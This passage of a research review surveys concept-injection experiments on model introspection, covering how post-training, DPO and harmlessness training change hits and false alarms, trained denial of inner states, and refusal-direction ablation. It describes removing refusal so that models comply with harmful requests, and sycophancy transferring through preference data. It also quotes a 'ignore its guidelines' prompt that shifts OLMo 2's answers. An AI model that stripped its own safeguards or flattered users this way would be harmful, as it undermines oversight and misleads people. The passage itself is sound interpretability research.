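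That direction is also only part of the explanation. When the researchers took concepts that Gemma3-27B often reports and swapped the component along it for one from a concept the model rarely reports, detection fell from 66% to 39%. When they kept that component and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44%. For 23% of the pairs they tested among often-reported concepts, the model reported an injection whether they added or subtracted the difference between the two concepts' vectors. That should not happen if the model had just one direction that meant yes, because subtracting a vector would then never work as well as adding it.

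Zou and colleagues found something similar in attention. For concepts that the models located well, the main changes in the gate heads' input were only 8 to 22% larger than for concepts they located badly, but the heads responded to those changes 20 to 80% more strongly. Whether a model reports a disturbance therefore depends partly on whether the disturbance matches what these heads respond to. A weak match is a detection problem, and lowering the threshold to recover such cases would also cause more false alarms.

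In the ten-word task, random noise of the same strength as the concept vectors produced no more reports than injecting nothing. So the models are not simply detecting a large disturbance. But they often cannot identify what they have detected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen3-235B made 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, and three quarters of them were "apple".

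In Gemma3-27B, naming the concept and answering yes also depend on partly different mechanisms. When the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept on 57.7% of trials. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%, although the same change had removed most of the yes answers. Much of the information about the concept was still in the network, and the model could use it once the researchers had supplied the yes.

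### Denials from a model that carries the signal

If a yes can be lost so late in the network, a no is weak evidence that the model has detected nothing. *Latent Introspection* tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that almost always denies injections. The researchers scripted both sides of a short first exchange and injected a concept only while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The only trace was in the key-value cache, which stores results of the model's earlier computation for attention to use when processing new tokens. The text was identical with and without an injection, so neither the model nor a reader could tell from it whether a concept had been injected.

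The researchers started the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be yes, rather than collecting and counting many answers. When they only described the experiment, the average probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explains how a transformer can access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. The probability of yes rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

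A difference of 0.1 percentage points is small, but vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a tiny shift is meaningful if it depends on the injection. Part of the network must then be responding to the injection, even if other parts outweigh it in the answer.

To see where the signal goes, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. The injection covered layers 21 to 42, but the probability of yes began to differ between injected and undisturbed runs only around layer 48. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of yes came close to 100% in the best conditions. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. This rise and fall appeared across prompts.

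Information about the concept itself followed the same pattern. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the lens to read which number it favoured. With nine equally likely options, perfect identification would give 3.17 bits and guessing would give none. The model reached 1.05 bits with the accurate description and the explanatory document, and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. Accuracy on some concepts overstates how well the model identified them. It picked "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that was the correct answer, but it also often picked it when the answer was something else.

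Injection did not make the model say yes to everything. With the accurate description of the experiment, it shifted answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. In an earlier set of 16 prompts, injecting real concepts raised the probability of yes by an average of 21.1 points, while random noise of the same size raised it by 0.24. But questions that the model finds confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With the explanatory document, the question about injection shifted clearly more than these did, by 39.1 points. With some other prompts it shifted less, so part of the effect there may come from uncertainty.

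#### A faded signal is not a high threshold

These figures show that the document lowered the threshold for a yes and also made the answers distinguish the two kinds of run far better. If we treat the probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, sensitivity ($d'$) rises from about 0.1 without the document to about 2.2 with it, while the criterion ($c$) falls from 2.8 to 1.3. A prompt that only lowered the threshold would have produced about 35% false alarms at the same 40% hit rate.

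A researcher who saw only the answers given without the document would conclude that the model was bad at detecting injections, even though much of the detection had already happened in the middle layers. Sensitivity measured from answers can be low because the network never picked up the signal or because it lost the signal before the output. A high threshold would make "yes" less likely in both injected and undisturbed runs, but in Qwen 32B the difference between the runs shrinks before it reaches the output.

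The document probably does more than protect the signal in the last layers. It may also strengthen the signal earlier, because with the accurate description of the experiment, it made the concept easier to identify from the middle layers.

The effect of the explanatory document does not generalise well. In Qwen2.5-72B, it raised accuracy, averaged over injected and undisturbed runs, from 55% to 88.6%, but other documents, including filler text, did about as well. In Llama-3.3-70B, it mostly made the model more likely to say yes. The model reported an injection in 97% of undisturbed runs, which reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen 32B was more accurate when asked the vaguer question of whether any concept seemed particularly salient than when asked the technical question, scoring 68 to 84% depending on the document. However, a model could answer the vaguer question simply because the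 concept was still active, without detecting that it had been injected.

#### Where else the signal fades

The fading itself is more consistent. It appeared in all three of these models, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found it in two much larger ones, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where these models denied an injection, the odds of yes over no in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control runs, then fell in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection lowered those odds, whereas a general pull towards yes would have raised them.

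Fading also occurs with concepts that were not injected. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) studied a version of Qwen3-14B trained to have an unusual habit that it did not mention when asked. The logit lens showed words related to the habit in the middle layers, but they weakened before the final layers. After the researchers added a small trained component that helps the model describe its habits, the words stayed prominent through the final layers and the model could report the habit.

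Late suppression may not be limited to self-reports. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the same lens to find where models suppress the correct answer when they count characters, a task that doesn't ask them about themselves. If late layers also suppress correct counts, the fading of a yes need not come from training to deny internal states. The lens also reads middle layers with a decoder made for the last one, so the size of a drop near the end may partly reflect that mismatch.

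Gates like those in Gemma3-27B could explain the fading in Qwen 32B, but the locations match only loosely. Gemma's top gate is about three quarters of the way up the network. At that depth in Qwen 32B, the signal is only beginning to appear, and it keeps growing for another ten layers or more. If gates cause the fading in Qwen 32B, they are probably much closer to the output. *Latent Introspection* describes a link as plausible but did not test it. The most direct test of whether post-training is responsible would be to repeat the experiment on the base version of Qwen 32B. If the signal fades there too, training the model as an assistant cannot be the original cause.

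## What each stage of training does to hits and false alarms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared the answers of base models and their chat versions in two other families, Gemma and Olmo, but not how the signal fades. Lindsey did something similar with several versions of Claude. The base models say yes more often than the chat models, but their yes-or-no answers don't separate real injections from imaginary ones at all. This suggests post-training does more than raise a threshold. If that were all it did, the base models would report more of both but separate them as well as the chat models do.

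### Gemma3-27B before and after post-training

A base model has no chat format, so the researchers wrote the exchange as plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines. Base Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials. When the researchers injected a concept, at strengths up to 4, it claimed this on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials, so its sensitivity ($d'$) is about zero.

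At strength 4, the chat model reports an injection on about 38% of injected trials and on none of the control trials. Its hit rate is nearly the same as the base model's, but the base model's false-alarm rate was 42%. A higher threshold would normally have lowered both rates. Allowing the curves to have different widths doesn't make a threshold change a plausible explanation. Even if the chat model's true false-alarm rate were 1%, a single pair of bell curves would fit both versions of Gemma only if the injected curve were more than fifty times as wide as the control curve.

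At strength 2, the base model answered yes just as often when nothing had happened, so its yes answers were uninformative. The chat model's hit rate is about three quarters lower, at only 10.8%, and a researcher who looked at hits alone would mistake this drop for the suppression of informative reports.

The plain-text script does not explain the base model's false alarms, because the chat model still raised none when the researchers gave it a plain-text script too, though it reported fewer injections. The chat model did raise false alarms when the researchers recast the exchange as a conversation between two named characters, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. Some of what post-training adds therefore seems specific to the assistant role rather than to the network as a whole. Even in that role, the model raises no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but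 a prompt containing "Trial 30" reliably makes it raise a false alarm about apples.

### The public checkpoints of Olmo-3.1-32B

The Gemma comparison treats post-training as a single stage. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the researchers could test the base model and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning. They used Lindsey's 50 original concepts.

The base model and the SFT checkpoint both raised many false alarms. At strength 4, the SFT checkpoint's hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero and the hit rate was roughly 10% (a difference of +9.8 points), making DPO the first stage at which a "yes" was informative.

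A score below zero is odd, because it means injecting a concept made the model less likely to answer yes. The grading may partly explain this, since the grader counts an incoherent answer as a no, and injections can make answers incoherent. A model that answers yes to almost everything would then lose some yes answers on injected trials only.

A very low threshold could also produce a negative score. Suppose the injected curve has the same peak as the control curve but is twice as wide. A model that says yes on 74% of control trials would then say yes on only 63% of injected trials, a difference of −11 points. If the threshold rose until false alarms fell to 0.6%, the hit rate would be 10.5%, a difference of +10 points. These differences are close to the two Olmo scores, even though only the threshold has changed. This explanation requires the SFT checkpoint to say yes on well over half of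 control trials. Still, the Olmo scores alone, unlike the Gemma scores, do not rule out that DPO mostly raised the threshold.

There is independent evidence that DPO did raise the threshold. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used disturbances that carry no meaning. While a model read a sentence, they either set a random share of its activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise, then asked the model whether a perturbation had occurred. Most of the eight models they tested said yes more often as the disturbance grew, but Olmo-3.1-32B rarely said yes. They checked its earlier training stages and found that DPO had made it less likely to say yes when uncertain, without lowering its sensitivity.

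The hypothesis predicts this pattern for harmlessness training, but the pattern appears at the DPO step, which made refusals slightly less common in the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model.

### What base models can already locate

The same models do much better when asked where a disturbance was. Fornasiere and colleagues showed Olmo two sentences, disturbed one, and asked which one it was. The base model chose correctly more often than chance, and every later checkpoint was right more than 95% of the time, including the SFT checkpoint, whose yes-or-no answers about injected concepts were less accurate than chance. The disturbances differ between the two tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that SFT removes the network's ability to detect changes in its own activations.

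Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a harder version with nine sentences, where guessing is right 11.1% of the time. They added either a concept vector or a random vector to one sentence in Olmo 3 32B, scaled to four times the typical size of the model's activations. The released base model identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at the first layer, but 37.7% of the time when they added it six layers later. A single poor result from a base model can therefore be due to the choice of layer as much as to the model.

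Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe to find the disturbed sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny fraction of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was still at chance. Even in the randomly initialized network, the probe reached 37.2%. The activations therefore contain information about the location almost from the start, and pretraining gradually teaches the model to use it in an answer. None of this required post-training, although Olmo's released base model has seen some instruction data.

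So DPO may connect a signal the network already carries to the word "yes", rather than create the detection of disturbances from nothing. Rubin and colleagues did not test this, and a large disturbance at the first layer may leave a cruder trace than a concept added in the middle layers. But this reading fits the evidence from Gemma3-27B, where the gates behind the default "No" respond only weakly to injections in the base model.

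Post-training can also change how a model uses what it represents in other judgements, sometimes for the worse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on questions about texts. Probes could identify which German texts an AI had written, but the models' answers mostly did not reflect this, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34 in $d'$. Post-training instead improved judgements of whether negated statements were true, correcting answers that several base models had got wrong. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the authorship judgement changed during SFT, not DPO. The stage that teaches Olmo to answer questions about injections may therefore not be the stage that matters for other reports.

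### Why comparing answers works and imitating them does not

DPO differs from SFT in its data, its loss function and its use of a reference model, so *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varied these separately. The researchers started from Olmo's SFT checkpoint and trained a small set of added weights on 5,000 random pairs from Olmo's public preference data. The standard loss for one pair is

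$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift towards the chosen answer is enough to make the loss small.

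| Training on top of the SFT checkpoint | Hits minus false alarms (points) | Injected trials where the model also named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 ± 2.4 | 1.7% |
| Olmo's official DPO | +9.8 ± 0.5 | 3.5% |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6% |
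| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0% |
| Imitating the chosen answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| Imitating the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8% |
| Imitating the rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |

Imitating the chosen answers left the model about where it had started, even though the DPO run used the same answers. The frozen copy isn't essential, because removing it made little difference, and a penalty for drifting away from it did not help the imitation run. The successful runs all push the model towards one answer and away from another, with the labels the right way round. DPO also worked when applied directly to the base model, without SFT (+8.4 ± 1.4).

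Shuffling the labels gave each pair an even chance of being swapped, which removed the preference but kept everything else. The model then scored close to zero, still 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, but whether its threshold is high or low cannot be inferred from this score.

The last column shows the share of trials on which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly. Every run except the reversed one raised this share, even the imitation runs that ruined the model's yes-or-no answers. A model can therefore learn to name a concept without learning when to say yes.

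#### How general the DPO effect is

The result depends on the settings. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the difference was only +5.8 points, and at 0.5 it vanished (−0.3 ± 2.8). The replication on base Gemma3-27B was much weaker. Its best DPO run reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's official chat model, and the setting that worked best for Olmo gave −4.9 ± 3.3. DPO on a few thousand pairs is evidently enough to produce some discrimination, but most of the finished Gemma's ability at this task must come from other data or stages, which outsiders can't inspect.

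#### What the model learns from the pairs

Ettinger and colleagues report that in many of the preference pairs, the chosen answer comes from a fairly large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. In these pairs, "chosen" means little more than "written by the larger model". Another model's judgement decides most of the remaining pairs.

Training of this kind can pass on traits that no single pair displays. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, though the data contained no overt examples of the behaviour. The larger Qwen model, which supplied chosen answers, gives in far more often than the small one,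 which supplied rejected answers, and Olmo learned this difference from pairs that looked neutral. Training only on pairs from these two models gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Training Olmo to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase.

That is close to the pattern for injected concepts, where the contrast matters, reversing it moves the model in the opposite direction, and imitation has little effect. Perhaps the larger Qwen model is also less likely to make claims about itself without some basis, and Olmo learns this from pairs about code or grammar. This is a guess by analogy, which researchers could test by measuring both Qwen models' false alarms on the injection question, then training Olmo on pairs from models with different false alarm rates.

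### Removing the safety data

In the most direct test of harmlessness data so far, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sorted Olmo's preference pairs into eight domains by topic, then trained on either all but one domain or a single domain. The table gives hits minus false alarms in percentage points.

| Domain | Without this domain | Only this domain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +11.5 ± 2.3 | +3.8 ± 2.7 |
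| Language-processing tasks | +11.1 ± 2.3 | +6.5 ± 2.5 |
| Instruction following | +11.6 ± 2.2 | +10.5 ± 2.3 |
| General | +13.1 ± 2.2 | +11.9 ± 2.3 |
| Code | +14.2 ± 2.3 | +8.3 ± 2.2 |
| Mathematics | +12.7 ± 2.2 | +7.8 ± 2.4 |
| Science | +11.9 ± 2.3 | +8.7 ± 2.3 |
| Multilingual | +8.3 ± 2.3 | +14.9 ± 1.8 |

Olmo doesn't learn to say yes at the right time mainly from the safety pairs. Training on all eight domains gave a score of +14.4 ± 1.6. Removing the safety pairs lowered it by 2.9 points, which is about the size of the error, and removing several other domains lowered it at least as much. Safety pairs alone gave the lowest score of any domain, which was hard to distinguish from zero. Multilingual pairs, which have no obvious connection with refusal or introspection, did as well alone as the full mixture.

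We can't tell from this whether safety pairs raise the threshold, because the researchers report only the difference between the hit and false alarm rates here. The +3.8 from safety pairs alone could come from a model that almost always answers no or from one that still says yes to nearly everything.

Even the runs without safety pairs involved some harmlessness training, because they started from the SFT checkpoint, and Olmo's SFT data include thousands of example refusals. Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy can pass from the answering models through neutral pairs. If other traits do too, any caution that Qwen 3 32B acquired in safety training could reach Olmo through the mathematics and code pairs. A cleaner experiment would leave safety examples out of both SFT and DPO, take the chosen answers from a helpful-only model, and report hits and false alarms separately.

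### Claude with and without harmlessness training

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with their helpful-only variants. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, more often than the other released models.

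The 20% is for the best combination of layer and strength, with 50 trials for each combination. Choosing the best will have inflated it somewhat, but probably not by much, since a slightly different prompt gave 18% in Opus 4.1. If we treat those successes as hits and apply the usual correction for zero false alarms, $d'$ is about 1.8 and $c$ about 1.7. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to have fairly good detection and a very high threshold. Its real hit rate may be higher, because Lindsey's count leaves out trials on which the model detected something but named the wrong concept.

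Some helpful-only variants raised many false alarms. The words they claimed to detect followed no clear pattern, though the helpful-only Opus 4 most often said "apple" or "elephant". But the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 named real injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Lindsey also found that some older released models were reluctant to take part in the exercise, and that their helpful-only variants did better.

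For those older models, this is good evidence for a raised threshold. When a model almost never says yes, with or without an injection, its answers don't show whether it can detect injections. If a variant built on the same base model can tell injections from control trials, then the base model can support detection, and the released model may detect injections but be reluctant to report them. This isn't proof, because the helpful-only training could have taught the variant to detect injections in a way that the ordinary training did not.

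The newer models fit this explanation less well. Opus 4 and 4.1, with full harmlessness training, had the best net scores of all the models, released or helpful-only. If that training had only traded hits for fewer false alarms, their helpful-only versions should have scored at least as well. Their result resembles the change from SFT to DPO in Olmo, where false alarms disappeared and the remaining yes answers became informative.

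Lindsey's scoring, however, understates how well models that often say yes can discriminate. The net score subtracts every false alarm but credits only those hits on which the model also named the right concept. Suppose a model says yes on 60% of injected trials and 30% of control trials, and names the concept correctly on a third of its hits. It discriminates, with a $d'$ of about 0.8, but its net score is 20 minus 30, or −10. Lindsey also tested some base Claude models and found fairly high false-alarm rates and no net score above zero. Because a model that discriminates can still score below zero, that result is weaker evidence of no discrimination than the nearly equal hit and false-alarm rates in base Gemma3-27B.

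The released models also differ from their variants in honesty training. This might teach a model not to claim an injected thought without some sign of one, which would remove false alarms but leave many of the hits. Harmlessness training might teach it to avoid strange claims about itself, true or not, which would remove hits as well as false alarms. A released Claude model has had both kinds of training, so its zero false alarms could come from honesty training and its low hit rate from harmlessness training.

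Separating them would take four variants of one model, one for each combination of the two kinds of training, and enough control trials to measure false alarms below 1%. Lindsey describes the set of Claude models as not well controlled, because they differ in many ways besides post-training. They are also several generations old, as Lindsey ran the experiments before the release of Sonnet 4.5.

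## Trained denial, and what happens when refusal is removed

When a researcher asks a chat model whether it detects an injected thought, the model may answer that it is a language model and has no thoughts to detect. It could give that answer regardless of what was happening in its network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that models learn to deny inner states while they learn to refuse, and that this habit keeps them from reporting injected thoughts they detect. The most direct test is to remove refusal from a trained model and ask again. In Gemma3-27B, this greatly increased correct detections and slightly increased false alarms. The interpretation of this result depends on where such denials come from and which of them a researcher can check.

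### How often models deny inner states

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) introduces DenialBench, a benchmark that measures how often models deny having preferences or experiences. It uses 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers, about 40 per model. Each conversation has three turns. In the first, the model says which creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment", and in the second it responds to that prompt. The third is a survey in which the model describes what its thinking was like and rates it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". The survey begins with facts about transformers and recent research on introspection, so that an honest description seems welcome. Another language model labels the first and third answers as denials, hedges or neither.

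The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and experiences in 18.0%. In 84 of the 115 models, neither rate was above 25%. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82 to 95% of conversations, and OLMo-2, an earlier generation of Olmo, did so in 82 to 87%. Meta's Llama models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never denied either. Another 17 models generally answered the first question without a denial, then denied having experiences in the survey. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% to 85%, and Kimi-K2.5's from 2.5% to 100%.

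A model that denied having preferences in the first turn was about four to six times as likely to issue a denial in the third. This may mostly reflect differences between models, since a few deny nearly every time.

Denial rates cluster by developer, which suggests to DeTure that each laboratory decides how much denial to train into its models. If so, harmlessness training does not have to produce denial. Llama chat models, for example, also refuse harmful requests but hardly ever deny having preferences.

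DeTure also argues that trained denial is a safety problem, because a model that has learned to misdescribe its own preferences may also misdescribe its intentions. The benchmark can't establish this because, as DeTure acknowledges, it can't show whether a denial is false. Naming a writing prompt on request doesn't show that a model enjoys anything, either. DeTure proposes future work to check whether models that deny more are also less faithful in their other reports.

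### Where the denial comes from

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the source of these denials in the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that predates most chatbot transcripts. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining data. The rate rises to about 2,664 per billion in the example answers for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and about 4,907 in its preference data. People decided what went into the example answers, whereas pretraining text is not chosen sentence by sentence.

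Šekrst then tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after each stage of training. One test measured the probability that the model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with the word "feelings". The probability was 0.13% after four trillion tokens of pretraining and 25% after supervised fine-tuning on roughly 0.65 billion tokens. Preference optimization with DPO barely changed it.

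Answers to direct questions about the model's inner life followed a different pattern. The base model affirmed having one in 30.0% of its continuations, the SFT checkpoint in 25.2%, the DPO checkpoint in 12.4% and the finished model in 8.0%. SFT thus taught the model the wording of a denial, and DPO caused the largest drop in affirmations.

Similarly, when researchers asked the Olmo-3.1-32B checkpoints about injected thoughts, the false alarms disappeared only with DPO. DPO may therefore teach a model to avoid odd claims about itself in general, whether about consciousness or injected thoughts. But the two models differ in size, generation and training data, so a proper test would ask the same checkpoints both sets of questions.

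OLMo 2's denial also depends on how it is prompted. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. Without the formatting that marks the text as a chat, it affirmed an inner life in 32.4% of its continuations, about as often as the base model. Šekrst concludes that the denial belongs to the assistant character and appears when the format evokes that character. Gemma3-27B's zero false-alarm rate also depends partly on its assistant role.

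#### Post-training does not always add denial

Across a larger set of models, post-training had no uniform effect on claims of distress. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 base models and their post-trained versions. Half the items describe distress, loss of control, personal flaws or ambitions such as gaining power. Post-training raised agreement with these items by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the change in individual models ranged from −0.39 to +0.41. The other half describe warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Agreement with those rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average.

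The average for distress may hide some suppression because it excludes eleven other pairs in which one model gave too few usable answers. The models without a score were post-trained ones that often refused. The comparison also mixes the effects of training and format, because the researchers forced the base models to pick a number but questioned the post-trained models through the normal chat format.

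Post-training clearly suppresses reports of distress in some models. Qwen3.5-35B's agreement with the distress items fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training, but it agreed with them much more when it answered as a typical person. It could still produce the content but did not apply it to itself. This fits DenialBench, where the Qwen 3.5 family denied more than any other. However, agreement rose after post-training in an earlier Qwen model of similar size.

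Among post-trained models, larger ones agreed less with the distress items (a correlation of −0.42 with size), while base models showed almost no trend (+0.11). Perhaps developers restrict self-description more tightly in their most capable models. Plisiecki and colleagues noticed this trend only when they analysed the data, so it still needs to be tested on a new set of models.

In the Olmo families, the distress scores changed mainly during SFT, whereas Šekrst found that DPO suppressed claims of consciousness the most. A model may therefore learn different denials at different stages, and a low score on one kind of question is weak evidence of how the model will answer another.

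### Denying consciousness and denying a disturbance

When a model answers "I have no thoughts, so I can't detect an injected one", it makes one claim about whether it has a mind and another about whether anything has disturbed its computation. Nobody can currently check the first claim, but the experimenter knows whether the second is true.

Šekrst sets out a condition that separates these claims. A report is evidence for a state only if the state helped produce the report. A researcher would test this by changing the state, keeping the prompt the same and seeing whether the answer changes. Concept injection is a test of this kind. Nobody knows how to switch a model's consciousness on or off, so the test can't be run on consciousness, and a trained denial of it is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. A developer can therefore teach a model not to claim consciousness without making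 it wrong about anything a researcher can measure. But if the model uses the same denial to answer a question about its computation, the answer can be measurably wrong.

There is good reason to discourage models from claiming consciousness, because such claims can reinforce delusions in some users. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, start from this concern and ask what else the training suppresses. They removed the refusal direction from three small chat models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and asked the models to rate how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10.

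| Subject | Original models | Refusal direction removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |

Removing refusal made the models readier to attribute minds to almost anything except humans, whom they already rated at 7.00 and whose score didn't change significantly. They attributed more mind even to robots and the ocean, about which they have no inside information, and their ratings of themselves did not differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots in general. So the first row doesn't show that refusal had been hiding something the models knew about themselves.

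Belief in God also rose, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the same three models, reported a rise of 2.94 on what appears to be the same question. This discrepancy makes the size of the effect on any single question doubtful, though both reports found a rise.

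These results suggest how refusal might interfere with reports of injections. In Llama-3-8B, instruction tuning widened the average angle between the direction for safe answers and the direction for attributing minds from 100° to 110°. There was no significant change when questions about the same subjects replaced mental attributes with physical ones, such as durability. Instruction tuning therefore made the model treat talk of non-human minds as slightly more like unsafe talk. The standard injection prompt refers to "thoughts" in the model's "mind", so a model with this association might be less likely to say yes even when it has evidence of an injection. If that is the mechanism, removing refusal should lower the threshold for saying yes, which would raise both hits and false alarms.

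### Removing refusal from Gemma3-27B

To test this in Gemma3-27B, the researchers behind *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computed a separate refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ for each of the 62 layers. While the model ran, they then subtracted some of whatever lay along that direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - w\,\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activation. With a weight $w$ of 1, the subtraction removes the activation's entire component along the refusal direction, and a smaller weight removes only part of it. The researchers divided the layers into 14 blocks and ran an automated search over 500 combinations of weights. A second language model scored each combination on how harmful and coherent the answers to harmful requests were. The search did not use injected concepts, so it could not have favoured weights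 because they improved detection.

They compared the original model with the ablated copy at injection strength 2, because the copy became less coherent at higher strengths.

| Gemma3-27B at strength 2 | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Injected trials where the model also named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

Hits rose by 53 percentage points and false alarms by 7, so most of the additional yes answers depended on the injection. If the copy had become more likely to say yes with or without an injection, the two rates would have risen by about the same amount.

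The rise in correct names is weaker evidence than it looks, because any change that produces more yes answers on injected trials will also produce more correct names. The original model named the concept in about 43% of its hits and the copy in about 38%, so naming rose roughly in line with hits. Gemma could also often name the concept after the researchers had supplied the "yes" for it, so a correct name does not show that the model noticed anything unusual.

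These rates also don't show whether injections now bias the copy more strongly towards answering yes in general. To find out, the researchers would have to put unrelated control questions to the copy as well as to the original. The paper recommends such checks for methods that boost introspection, including tests of whether the model starts to make other unusual claims.

The gates behind the default No still work in the copy with refusal removed, so refusal must use a different mechanism to make the model less likely to report an injection. It may increase the evidence the model needs to overcome the gates' effect.

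### The same test in five models

The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler procedure in five models: Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B, Olmo-3.1-32B and, again, Gemma3-27B. For each model, they used a single weight for all layers and chose the smallest one that made the model answer at least three of ten harmful requests. They estimated the detection rate from the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, rather than from written answers.

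Removing refusal increased the difference between hits and false alarms in all five models, in at least some settings. The largest increase for each model ranged from 14.6 percentage points in Olmo to 58.2 in Gemma3-27B. These are the best results across several layers and strengths, so they overstate the typical effect. At strength 2, the average gain across layers was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in Olmo.

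The main weakness of this replication is how it measures false alarms. For each layer and strength, the researchers ran 500 injected trials but only ten control trials. A single false alarm therefore changes the estimated rate by ten percentage points, which is most of Olmo's peak gain. Even a model with no false alarms in ten trials could have a true rate of about 26%. The experiment shows that removing refusal increases yes answers to injections in several model families, but it can't measure the accompanying false alarm rate.

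The control for damage to the network is more convincing. The researchers also removed random directions of matching size, and in most settings hits minus false alarms stayed at or below the original level, so the gain depends on which direction they removed. This was worth checking because random directions had about as much effect as the refusal direction in the earlier experiment on Qwen3-14B.

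Olmo's small response is hard to reconcile with a simple link between denying inner states and missing injections. OLMo-2 was among the models that denied inner states most in DenialBench, so its successor might be expected to have many hidden detections to recover. The newer generation may deny less, or it may have fewer hidden detections. Its official DPO checkpoint reported only about 10% of injections at strength 4.

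### Training models to stop denying

Removing the refusal direction changes much more than what a model says about itself, since the copy also answers harmful requests. The researchers therefore tried a narrower change, using DPO to train the same five finished models to prefer answers that affirmed an inner state over answers that denied it. If the denial itself suppresses reports, this should raise hits even though the training never mentions injections.

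They made four sets of about 1,000 pairs and took a fifth from Olmo's ordinary preference data:

| Set | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Says that the model has emotions or experiences | Gives the standard denial |
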